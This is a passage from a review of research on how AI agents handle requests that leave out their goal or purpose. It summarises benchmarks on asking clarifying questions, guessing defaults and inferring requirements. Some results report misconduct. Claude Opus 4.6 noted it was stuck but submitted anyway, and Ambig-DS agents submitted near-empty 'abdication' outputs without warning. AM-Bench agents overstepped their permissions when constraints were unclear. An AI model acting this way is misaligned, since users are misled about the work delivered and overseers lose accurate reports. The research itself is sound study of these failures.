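where L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, ρ₀ is the example's ratio before fine-tuning, and λ is a weight that Liu and colleagues set at 0.3. Suppose an example starts with a ratio of 1.5 and drifts down to 1.1. The term inside the average is log(1.5/1.1), or about 0.31, which adds about 0.09 to that example's loss. If the ratio stays at 1.5 or above, the penalty is zero.

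TPNLL raised average success on types of task held out of training from 42.5 to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1 to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8 to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also reduced blue-instead-of-red errors. The alternative task has to resemble the real one. Random alternatives gave results close to ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because the recorded response was already unlikely under an unrelated task. A version for reinforcement learning raised success by 4 to 13 points.

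All these gains come from tests with complete task descriptions. A model that makes better use of a stated task won't necessarily ask what the task is when the request doesn't say.

### Detecting, asking and using the answer

Asking helps only if the model asks about the right thing and then uses the answer. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured these steps separately for coding agents. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 real software problem reports, leaving out most of the detail a programmer would need. A simulated user had the full report.

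In the detection test, the agent received either the full or the short version of a report and could ask questions. A good agent would ask questions only about the short reports. The researchers tried three prompts, ranging from a neutral mention that questions were allowed to a warning that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Short reports with no question, neutral prompt | Short reports with no question, strong prompt | Full reports with a needless question, strong prompt |
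|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With the strong prompt, Llama asked about nearly everything, so it was no better at telling the reports apart than Qwen 3 Coder, which didn't ask. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 89% accuracy. DeepSeek-v2 asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, and the study doesn't explain why.

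This test can't distinguish failing to notice a gap from noticing it and carrying on, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a gap as detected only if the agent asked about it within the first three turns. The distinction matters for Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked when questions were optional. In a separate test that required questions, it asked about six per report and obtained more information than any other model, so it could evidently work out what to ask when it had to.

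Claude Sonnet 4 got almost as much information with about four questions, because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Llama's questions were often too general to help, such as whether any workarounds existed.

When models had to ask questions, every model solved more of the short reports than it did without questions, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full reports, and Llama only 54%. Some of the remaining gap arose because models ignored the answers. Qwen 3 Coder would ask which files needed changing, get the answer, then search the code for the same files anyway.

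Newer models can also struggle to use what they learn from asking. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 ambiguous questions about company accounts. A question about Meta's 2023 operating income, for example, could refer to the whole company ($46.75 billion) or its main segment ($62.87 billion). The prompt listed asking the user a question as one of three possible actions, and GPT-5 asked in 98.8% of cases, usually about the right kind of ambiguity. It still gave the intended answer only 20.2% of the time, compared with 95.4% when it was told the intended meaning at the start.

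The questions had to be answerable with yes or no, which makes the task harder, and people scored only 30% on a sample of 50. GPT-5's high rate of asking is also weak evidence that it noticed the ambiguity. Every question in the set was ambiguous, so a model that asked out of habit would also have had a high rate.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

Often nobody can see what is missing until the work is under way. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks around this problem, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators planted three to five *blockers* in each task, 1,131 in total. A blocker is a piece of information that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and that the agent needs but can't guess or look up. In one task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a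 quick stop is. The agent can question a simulated human, who answers only if the question is about a blocker.

Most blockers were invisible at the start. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and related business information, but only 11% from the request alone. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most blockers.

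Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1. It combines precision P, the share of questions that concern a blocker, with recall R, the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the paper's example, an agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so it gains little by asking about everything.

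The four models in the study, all from early 2026 or before, solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but only 5–39% when they had to ask for it. On the software engineering tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The scoring is harsh, since an agent must resolve every blocker to pass, but no model asked about more than 36% of the software blockers.

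Trinh and colleagues used a judge model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models seldom noticed that something was missing. They formed a wrong belief and acted on it confidently, and the option to ask barely changed how they failed. By contrast, in 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that the judge classed as alignment problems, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

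Training can make models better at asking for information they need. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a small reward for each question about a blocker, a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its results on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of things to check.

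Instructions to ask and an easier way to do it can help too, though how much depends on the harness. In *HiL-Dynamics* (2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues tested commercial coding tools on the same tasks. When given detailed instructions to ask and a tool for asking, OpenAI's Codex went from solving 7% to 53%, while Anthropic's Claude Code went only from 3% to 15%. Codex asked almost ten times as many questions. The agents used the added tool much more effectively than the products' built-in question tools, and some products discouraged or blocked questions once coding had begun. The harness, rather than a failure to notice that information was missing, may therefore explain some of the agents' earlier silence. Both tools still did much worse than agents given all the information, and Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agents asked well enough but didn't know when to ask.

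Models have improved a great deal since then. By early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3 on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. These scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved within three attempts. They are not fully comparable with the original study, in which Opus 4.6 averaged about 24%, but the rise within the leaderboard is still large. GPT-5.6-Sol, which acted so readily on "xxxx", scored only 32.3, so the latest models might well do better on the "xxxx" test too.

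Agents on the leaderboard have some help. Their instructions say that a knowledgeable person is available and tell them to ask about anything they can't resolve. Developers can also prepare for the two-thirds of the tasks that are public.

### Which failure is more common in recent models

Whether models notice and stop seems to depend on how obvious it is that the goal is missing. When the task was blank, models with readable reasoning often noticed and proceeded anyway. Almost every time DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted, it had already written down what was wrong, so better detection would hardly have helped it.

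Models seem to miss gaps more often when the gaps are less obvious. Wen and colleagues studied research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They sorted responses by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing the gap. Their prompts did not mention that a query might be incomplete. On the vaguest queries, GPT-5.4 showed no sign of noticing in 55 to 74% of runs, depending on the set of questions, and asked in 13 to 18%. Tongyi DeepResearch, a smaller model trained for this work, showed no sign in 80 to 93%. A model can notice a gap without mentioning it, so these figures are upper limits on how often the agents failed to notice. Still, they are consistent with what Trinh and colleagues found in the GPT models' failed runs.

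A missing purpose is probably one of the less obvious gaps, since the manager's request seems complete without it. The recent gains on HiL-Bench may not carry over to such a request. An agent on that benchmark has a reason to stop because it runs into something it can't settle, such as a missing time limit for a pit stop. An agent summarising the contract can reach the end of page two without running into anything like that.

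## What models produce when the goal is left out

Agents that aren't told what to produce usually end up with nothing usable. When a request specifies the output but not its purpose, as the manager's does, the result tends to look finished even when it answers the wrong question.

### Tasks with no stated deliverable

Huang and colleagues tested five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses. They ran each combination three times on every version of each AM-Bench task, one complete and six incomplete. A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task without breaking its rules.

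| Version of the task | Success | Runs in which the agent asked the user something | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |

(Unclear constraints mainly led agents to overstep their permissions, which is a separate problem.)

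Huang and colleagues judged every run against the original goal, which the agent had never seen, and tried to remove hints of it from the tools, so the 12.5% doesn't mean that the agents did poor work in the other runs. In the line-counting task, the agent knew only which text file to use and had to guess that it should count the lines. Nobody replied to questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as a failure. In 80.0% of the runs with a missing goal, the agent broke no rules but didn't finish. GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness had 112 such runs. It asked for information in 55 of them and ended without asking in the other 57.

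Many of the successes were probably lucky guesses. When the goal was missing, 23.8% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts, but only 3.4% succeeded all three times. With complete instructions, 85.0% succeeded at least once and 67.0% succeeded all three times.

Agents succeeded twice as often with an ambiguous goal as with a missing one, but they asked questions less than half as often. A request for "a suitable summary" of the text file gives the agent something to do. GLM-5.3 in Codex used tools that served some other goal in 72.8% of runs with an ambiguous goal, compared with 27.2% when the goal was missing. A request that omits only its purpose gives an agent more to work on, so it would probably prompt even fewer questions.

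### How much answered questions might recover

Huang and colleagues estimated what the agents' questions would have been worth if somebody had answered them. For each run, let J be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let C be 1 if the agent asked the user something and 0 if it didn't. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with complete instructions. The estimated result is

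J_est = (1 − C) × J + C × F.

The adjustment replaces the actual result, J, of each run in which the agent asked a question with F, the success rate of the same model and harness with complete instructions. Other runs keep their actual result. For example, if an agent asks what to do with the text file and stops, J is 0, but the run counts as 0.67 if the same model and harness succeeded in two of three runs with complete instructions. Across all runs with a missing goal, this raises average success from 12.5% to 36.6%. The agents asked in 31.8% of those runs, and the scores of the runs where they asked rose by about 0.76 on average, which accounts for the 24-point increase.

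The estimate rests on the generous assumptions that one exchange restores everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. Experiments with real replies give reason to doubt this. In FinInteract, GPT-5 asked about almost every ambiguous question but still gave the intended answer only a fifth of the time. The 300-second limit on each run matters less, because it cut off 6.2% of the runs with a missing goal, and excluding those raises success only to 13.2%.

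Even under these assumptions, most of the loss remains, because the formula gives no credit for runs in which the agent never asks. If every agent had asked in every run, the estimate would equal the 76.5% for complete instructions. Agents actually asked in only 37.0% of the failures that complete information could have repaired.

How often agents asked depended partly on the harness. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. When the goal was missing, the rate ranged from 5.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna in Codex to 61.8% for both DeepSeek models in NullClaw. The larger DeepSeek model asked in only 12.5% of these runs in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6-Sol stayed between 31.9 and 38.2% in all four harnesses. The harness therefore seems to have a large effect on how often some models ask and little effect on others. Without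 NullClaw, the rates differ more between models than between harnesses. Huang and colleagues didn't establish which feature of NullClaw prompts the questions.

### Software projects with a client to ask

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when someone does answer the model's questions. Its 100 tasks were built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It can ask any number of questions of a simulated client who knows the full requirements, and another model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. The agent chooses when to stop asking, then builds the software without further contact. It passes only if the software passes every acceptance test.

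Li and colleagues also gave two of the models the same tasks with no client and with the full requirements supplied at the start.

| | No contact | Questions first | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, projects passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, projects passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, single requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, single requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

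Without contact with the client, the agents still met more than a third of the requirements by inferring them from the files or guessing correctly. That was almost never enough to complete a whole project, because a project had about five requirements and one wrong guess would fail it. The 5 and 6% figures exaggerate how badly the agents misjudged what clients wanted. The hidden information included technical conventions, such as how to start the program and how to format its output, so an agent could understand the client's business perfectly and still fail a test because it chose a different format.

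Li and colleagues tested nine models that could ask a client questions, and the models passed between 39% (GLM-5.3 Flash) and 67% (GPT-6 Astra) of the projects. The instructions told the models to clarify missing details, so the results don't show how often they would have asked unprompted. The models also stopped asking early. In typical conversations, the client had fully explained only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, when the model declared itself ready.

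Misunderstanding the replies was a smaller problem. Li and colleagues had a separate copy of each agent answer 512 questions about what the software should do. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the copy answered incorrectly in 2.8 to 6.4% of cases and incompletely in another 2.4 to 14.9%.

In SWE-Clar, agents did much worse when they could also ask while coding, even though HIL-BENCH showed that many gaps appear only during the work. GPT-5.6-Luna passed 26% of the projects instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash 13% instead of 39%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused assumptions they had already built into the code with the client's later answers. Clients in the real Upwork conversations also gave most of the missing information early. On average, 69.2% of the requirements that emerged after the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange.

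### Research reports that answer a neighbouring question

Acceptance tests expose a wrong guess, but a research report has no such test. It can be accurate throughout and still be about something the reader didn't need. Wen and colleagues measured this by removing information from complete research questions. They chose the three kinds that researchers had most often added when rewording their own queries:

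- scope, such as a period, place or group of people
- precise technical terms
- preferences about the answer, such as its format or the criteria it should use

A model then deleted or blurred this information in questions from three existing benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the rewritten questions. The vaguest version of each question contained none of this information. A judge model scored every report against a rubric listing what a good answer to the complete question should contain.

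One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils removed. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, the research agent DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs and coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In another question, "a fungus" replaced the name of a fungus that traps worms. The report went off topic, covering other species and the structure of mushrooms, and the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

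The table shows the results for the vaguest versions, with the range across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Fall in rubric score | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 36–63% | 0.2–1.0% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with the same tools | 26–65% | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 40–60% | 0.5–2.0% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Some fall was inevitable, since the agents hadn't seen the full question. The citations weren't especially good to begin with, but they were no worse in the reports that missed the point. Wen and colleagues checked how many of the cited documents supported the claims attached to them. The share went from 50.5 to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9 to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. This is worrying because a reader who checked every reference would find nothing to suggest that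 the report had answered a different question.

This is the clearest measurement so far of work that is well sourced but doesn't meet the need, but the citation check covered only two agents and two of the three benchmarks. The largest falls in score, of 60% or more, all came from the third benchmark. On the other two, the scores of the two checked agents still fell substantially, by 26 to 45%.

Leaving out a detail did not always lower the score. DR Tulu scored full marks on a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema even when the question omitted the severity, because its report covered severe cases anyway. On a question about purifying biogas, its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84 when the question's technical terms were made vaguer.

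Preferences are the closest of the three kinds to purpose, because they can include the intended audience and the criteria for a decision. Removing only the preferences usually had a small effect, often too small to be statistically significant. On one benchmark, it lowered the agents' scores by less than 0.02 points. This may be because a research report's purpose matters less than its subject. It may also be because the rubrics mostly list what a report should cover, so a judge using them might barely penalize a report that was meant for a hospital manager but written for a chemist.

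In three of the four kinds of rewritten question, reports that stated an assumption lost more than reports that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Agents probably comment on the worst gaps and pass over the mild ones, where a sensible guess is easier, so this doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. It does show that stating an assumption doesn't make the report any less wrong until the user reads it and replies.

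Wen and colleagues also traced each word in the agents' searches to the user's question, an earlier search, a document the agent had already found, or none of these. With vaguer questions, fewer words came from the user, and in most cases more came from none of the three sources. Those words most likely came from what the model learned in training. The tracing can't prove this, but it fits the tranexamic acid report, in which the agent had to specify the kind of bleeding itself. The agents also moved between aspects of a topic more often instead of narrowing their search. They found more new documents but didn't use more terms from them. Further reading was unlikely to help, since no document could show which patients the user had in mind.

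### Prediction models for the wrong quantity

Data scientists often ask an agent to build a program that predicts something from a table of past records. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) took complete exercises of this type and made one decision in each ambiguous. In 51 tasks, they hid which column to predict. One exercise originally asked for the number of bicycles hired, in a column called "count". They renamed the column "val_1", added an invented "val_2" with the same spread of values, and asked the agent to predict "value". In 61 other tasks, they hid how they would score the predictions. In one, which involved finding cactuses in aerial photographs, the agent could no longer tell whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

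Five agents, using models up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63% of the first set. Their programs ran, and the scoring software accepted the files. Random guessing between two equally plausible columns would be wrong about half the time, so these error rates are weak evidence about the agents' judgement. It is more informative that at most 4% of final answers raised the issue in a way that let the user correct it, even though some agents had acknowledged the ambiguity while working.

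In the scoring tasks, 16 to 62% of runs failed without any warning. Some agents built a proper model but for the wrong scoring method, for example giving yes-or-no answers when the task needed a ranking by probability. More often they submitted something that took almost no work, such as the same value for every row. Stoisser and colleagues call this "abdication" and count it as a response to the missing information. That is doubtful for some models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted such files just as often when it could ask about the scoring, in 33% of runs, and GPT-5.4 Nano's rate fell only from 49 to 46%.

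In the column tasks, agents recovered most of their lost performance when they could ask one question of up to 50 words and get a truthful reply. They then chose the wrong column in only 2 to 24% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.56 with complete instructions, 0.32 with blurred ones, and 0.52 with blurred ones when it could ask a question.

The models' questions depended heavily on how the prompt invited them. Under a cautious prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the blurred columns and none of the clear ones, which is nearly ideal, while GPT-5.4 never asked about the blurred scoring. A more encouraging prompt produced more useful questions but also many needless ones. On column tasks that were clear, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style.

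These tasks are artificial, since real columns rarely have names like "val_1". The agents in the main test also could not ask questions and could only have mentioned their doubt. But a company that asks for a forecast of "demand" may well have one column for orders and another for deliveries, and forecasts of the two would look equally professional.

### What takes the place of the missing goal

The experiments suggest that when a model proceeds without asking what a task is for, it bases its goal on the most common case in its training data, on whatever is in the prompt, or on a rule it makes up.

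Microsoft's blog post *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026) illustrates the first two. In an empty chat, a model asked to recommend a framework for a web application will probably name React, which dominates the code it learned from. If the project already contains files for Svelte, a rival framework, it will recommend Svelte. The post is an opinion piece with no measurements, but Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, using questions about Indian investment funds.

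They chose these funds because they could calculate the right answer for every reading of a question. "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has one answer for people who buy directly (14.72% a year over three years) and another for people who buy through a distributor (13.97%). The return also depends on whether someone invested once or every month. Some questions came from an investor who had "been investing since 2021", which suggests regular payments. In all 81 answers where a model chose between single and monthly payments without saying so, it assumed a single payment.

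When the investor's country of residence was missing from the records, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for Indian residents in 20 of 20 runs. GPT-4.1 applied a tax rule that India had replaced in July 2024, after the model's training data ended. The usual case that a model assumes can therefore be out of date as well as wrong for the person asking. This is partly a weakness of older models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the facts they needed about the investor in all 20 of their runs, without a reminder.

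Defaults can also be very consistent, which makes them hard to spot. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote ten programs for each exercise in a set of short Python exercises with incomplete instructions. All ten programs behaved the same way for 50.3 to 73.0% of the exercises, depending on the model and the version of the set. A user who repeats a request and gets the same result each time may conclude that the request was clear, when the model has repeated the same guess.

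Models can follow nearby context instead of the user's request. Yadav and colleagues asked models for the net inflow into a group of funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The only figure available was labelled "growth" and measured the change in the funds' total value. GPT-4.1 reported it as the net inflow, overstating the true amount almost threefold. Across questions like this, three models were wrong in 96 of 126 answers, compared with 7 of 126 when they could see every candidate figure clearly labelled. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 of 126 and mostly pointed out the problem or asked.

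Even a table's layout affected the answers. When current models listed the returns for both ways of buying a fund, they began with the one in the first column in 130 of 145 answers. This does little harm when an answer includes both figures, but a two-page summary has to leave things out, and an arbitrary column order could affect what it includes.

Invented rules are the hardest to anticipate. In the bicycle exercise, one agent made up its own definition of the quantity to predict, with no support in the request or the data. Similarly, the agent that bought grey curtains treated an earlier click as the user's requirement.

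*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, suggests that models can avoid such inventions when told to. The models received reference material that covered only part of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to keep to the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%, respectively. The same sentence would help less with the manager's contract summary, because every statement in it could come straight from the contract and the model would still have to decide which ones to include.

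Checking an answer against its sources misses the error of silently picking one reading of a vague question. Yadav and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the data and an explanation of what each figure measured, and had it judge whether answers matched the questions. It caught most of the mislabelled figures but passed 42 of 52 answers that had made this error, because each did answer the question as worded.

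## Inferring the purpose from the surroundings instead of asking

A model can often find the purpose that a request leaves out. A manager who wants a contract summary may keep the contract in a folder named after next week's board meeting, and a model that looked there would not need to ask. The strongest alternative to a clarifying question is to treat the instruction as evidence about what the person wants and infer the rest from whatever else is available. This takes none of the user's time, and it can turn up things the user doesn't know.

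### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question that many models got wrong spread online. A Mastodon user called Kévin told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). The person should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

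Wunderlich ran the *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* for Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models, and asked each model ten times whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Only five chose driving every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33 never did, including GPT-5.2, every Llama and Mistral model, and every Claude model except Opus 4.6. Some correct answers had absurd reasons, such as when Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. Of 10,000 people given the same two choices, only 71.5% said drive.

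IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took the results as proof that AI isn't intelligent and defenders who blamed the question for being unclear. Others thought a model should ask a question back, such as "Why are you going to the car wash?" Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, replied that this "would get annoying really quickly." His colleague Marina Danilevsky agreed that constant questions would drive people crazy, but added that people also get angry when a model jumps to conclusions.

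In this case Hay is right, because the person has already said why they are going. The only missing fact is where the car is, and someone whose car was already at the car wash would hardly ask whether to drive there. The models had the purpose and didn't use it. (They couldn't have asked anything in Wunderlich's test, which allowed only "walk" or "drive".)

Jo's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this reading. On its own, the model got the question wrong in all 20 attempts. When Jo added facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, the model answered correctly 30% of the time. When the instructions instead made it write down the situation and the task before choosing, it answered correctly 85% of the time. In all 17 of those correct answers, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had written about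 getting the person there.

That result came from one question and one model, and the remedy's success depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when the same framework was the whole prompt. When the framework was inside a long production prompt, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one version of that prompt and 6 times out of 20 with another.

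### Inferring a requirement that isn't there

A model that says "drive" may not have thought about the car at all, because it may have learned that driving is the safer answer to questions like this. To find out, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, paired each question with a nearly identical one in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, can walk. They scored each model by its selectivity,

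S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often the model chooses driving (or its equivalent) when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it makes the same choice when the requirement is gone. A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

On 100 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but 18% of the time it acted on one that was absent, which gave it a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, and the people who checked the pairs scored 0.87. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the people, and only slightly. Models still did worst on questions like the original, where something has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

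A model that infers what people want can also infer a purpose that isn't there. If it wrote every contract summary for a board, it would look perceptive in a test containing only requests from boards. Instructions to think harder didn't fix this. Li and colleagues tested three, including one to list the conditions for reaching the goal, on four models each. Only one of the twelve combinations of instruction and model improved selectivity, by 0.04.

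Models can also notice that a request can't work as described and still go along with it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 such requests, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and included figures that could prompt a model to start calculating. GLM-5.1 refused 27.1% of them for the right reason. On another 44.0%, it recognised the problem but went along with the request. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that a strong model had failed, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

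### What the payment records show and the owner doesn't know

Unlike the person with the dirty car, people who commission larger projects often can't answer questions about them. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu and colleagues give the example of an online shop where payments keep timing out. The owner tells an agent, "Add a retry module to pay again." The shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so trying again would charge the customer twice.

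Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements:

- *Stated requirements* are those the user puts in the instruction, based on a partial and perhaps mistaken understanding of the task. The owner's is to retry payments that time out.
- *True requirements* are the conditions that the finished work must meet, whether or not anybody has thought of them. In the shop, they include charging each order exactly once.
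- *Inferred requirements* are the agent's current estimate of the true ones, which it can revise as it reads files and runs experiments.

In their notation, each true requirement r is a test that the project, in state x, either passes (1) or fails (0). The outcome is the product

U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x),

so a single failure makes it zero. They call an agent *outcome aligned* if it delivers work for which U = 1 while the stated requirements are still incomplete.

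If an owner asks for a module that retries timed-out orders, an agent that takes the request literally builds it, and the owner later hears from customers who were charged twice. Several rounds of correction may follow. An outcome-aligned agent reads the payment records first, sees that the customer has already been charged for the timed-out order, and completes it without charging them again.

A clarifying question would have been of limited help. If the agent had asked what to do after a timeout, the owner would presumably have said to try again, since that was the plan. Asking what the retry was for would have been more useful, because the answer, that every order should be paid once, would have given the agent a reason to check whether that was happening. The owner would then have supplied what van Lamsweerde calls the goal, but the agent would still have had to find the facts about the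 domain, and the decisive one is in the logs.

### How TiGanEval tests inference

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 64 tasks, around cases like this one. Forty tasks are in software engineering and 24 are in research, such as planning measurements or machine learning experiments. Each has five true requirements that a program can check. AI agents made the tasks by rewriting fully specified ones as projects whose owners understand only part of what is needed. Human reviewers then checked that the evidence in each project was enough to determine every requirement and that no file stated the answer outright. The opening instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50%, and two in 11%.

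The agent can read and edit files, run experiments, ask the owner questions and submit its work up to four times. A simulated user plays the owner and has only the information the owner would have. After a failed submission, the simulated user is told about one visible consequence, such as an order charged twice, but is never shown the rule that the agent broke. It then writes a new message to the agent.

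Liu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agent received a complete specification. In the second, it received an incomplete instruction and a prompt explaining that the owner's messages are evidence and may be wrong about causes. In the third, it received the same incomplete instruction and a prompt to treat it as the whole specification and infer nothing further. This literal version is a control, and agents may not behave that way without being told to.

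The table gives the results for the eight frontier models, after the first submission unless the heading says otherwise.

| Model | Requirements met, literal | Requirements met, as evidence | Requirements met, full specification | Tasks completed, as evidence | Tasks completed, as evidence, within four submissions | Tasks completed, full specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
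| GPT-5.6-Terra | 28.1% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.9% | 41.6% | 84.1% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 94.1% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3% | 66.3% | 94.4% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.6% | 58.4% | 93.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 30.6% | 55.3% | 94.4% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

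Treating the instruction as evidence raised the share of requirements met by 16 to 34 percentage points over literal execution. That is far more than the variation between repeated runs, which was at most 4.3 points for the two models that Liu and colleagues ran three times. But every model's task completion rate was 53 to 67 points lower than with the full specification.

The completion rates understate the agents' ability to infer requirements, because missing one requirement fails the whole task. On average, the instructions covered about 0.7 requirements out of five, and the agents met 2.1 to 3.5 on the first attempt. Ordinary competence explains part of the difference, since even the literal agents met 1.3 to 2.5.

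Inference worked better for software than for research. The agents met 56 to 81% as many requirements as they did with the full specification on the software tasks, compared with 30 to 66% on the research tasks. An agent that misses a software requirement can often run the program and see something go wrong, but leaving a control out of an experiment doesn't cause a crash, so the agent has to learn from the project's records that the control was needed. A test plan or a contract summary is more like the research tasks, because it produces no error when it serves the wrong purpose.

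When the owner complains, they report a symptom, and the agent still has to work out the rule behind it. Agents fixed 45% of the reported problems in the next submission and another 15% in the one after. They fixed the other 40% in neither, although the same models met 84% of the requirements behind those problems when the specification spelled them out.

Liu and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models and nothing from the GPT-6 family, so the strongest current models may do better.

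### When the owner does say what the work is for

One of the tasks shows that a stated purpose isn't enough. An owner called Marek wants a program to check every night whether a company's services still have the settings they should. He explains in his message that the duty operator needs a list to work through at seven each morning and that he himself needs one compliance figure for a Monday review, so asking him why he wanted the program would have added little.

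His message still leaves out four of the five requirements. For example, a file in the project explains that the Monday figure has to cover every service on the company's declared list. GPT-5.6-Luna met one requirement on its first submission and all five on its fourth, after three messages from Marek. Kimi-K3 worked out two unstated requirements from the records before submitting, so its first submission met three. GPT-5.6-Sol met two on its first submission and never improved. Its first repair removed only one symptom of a problem, and it then submitted the same work twice.

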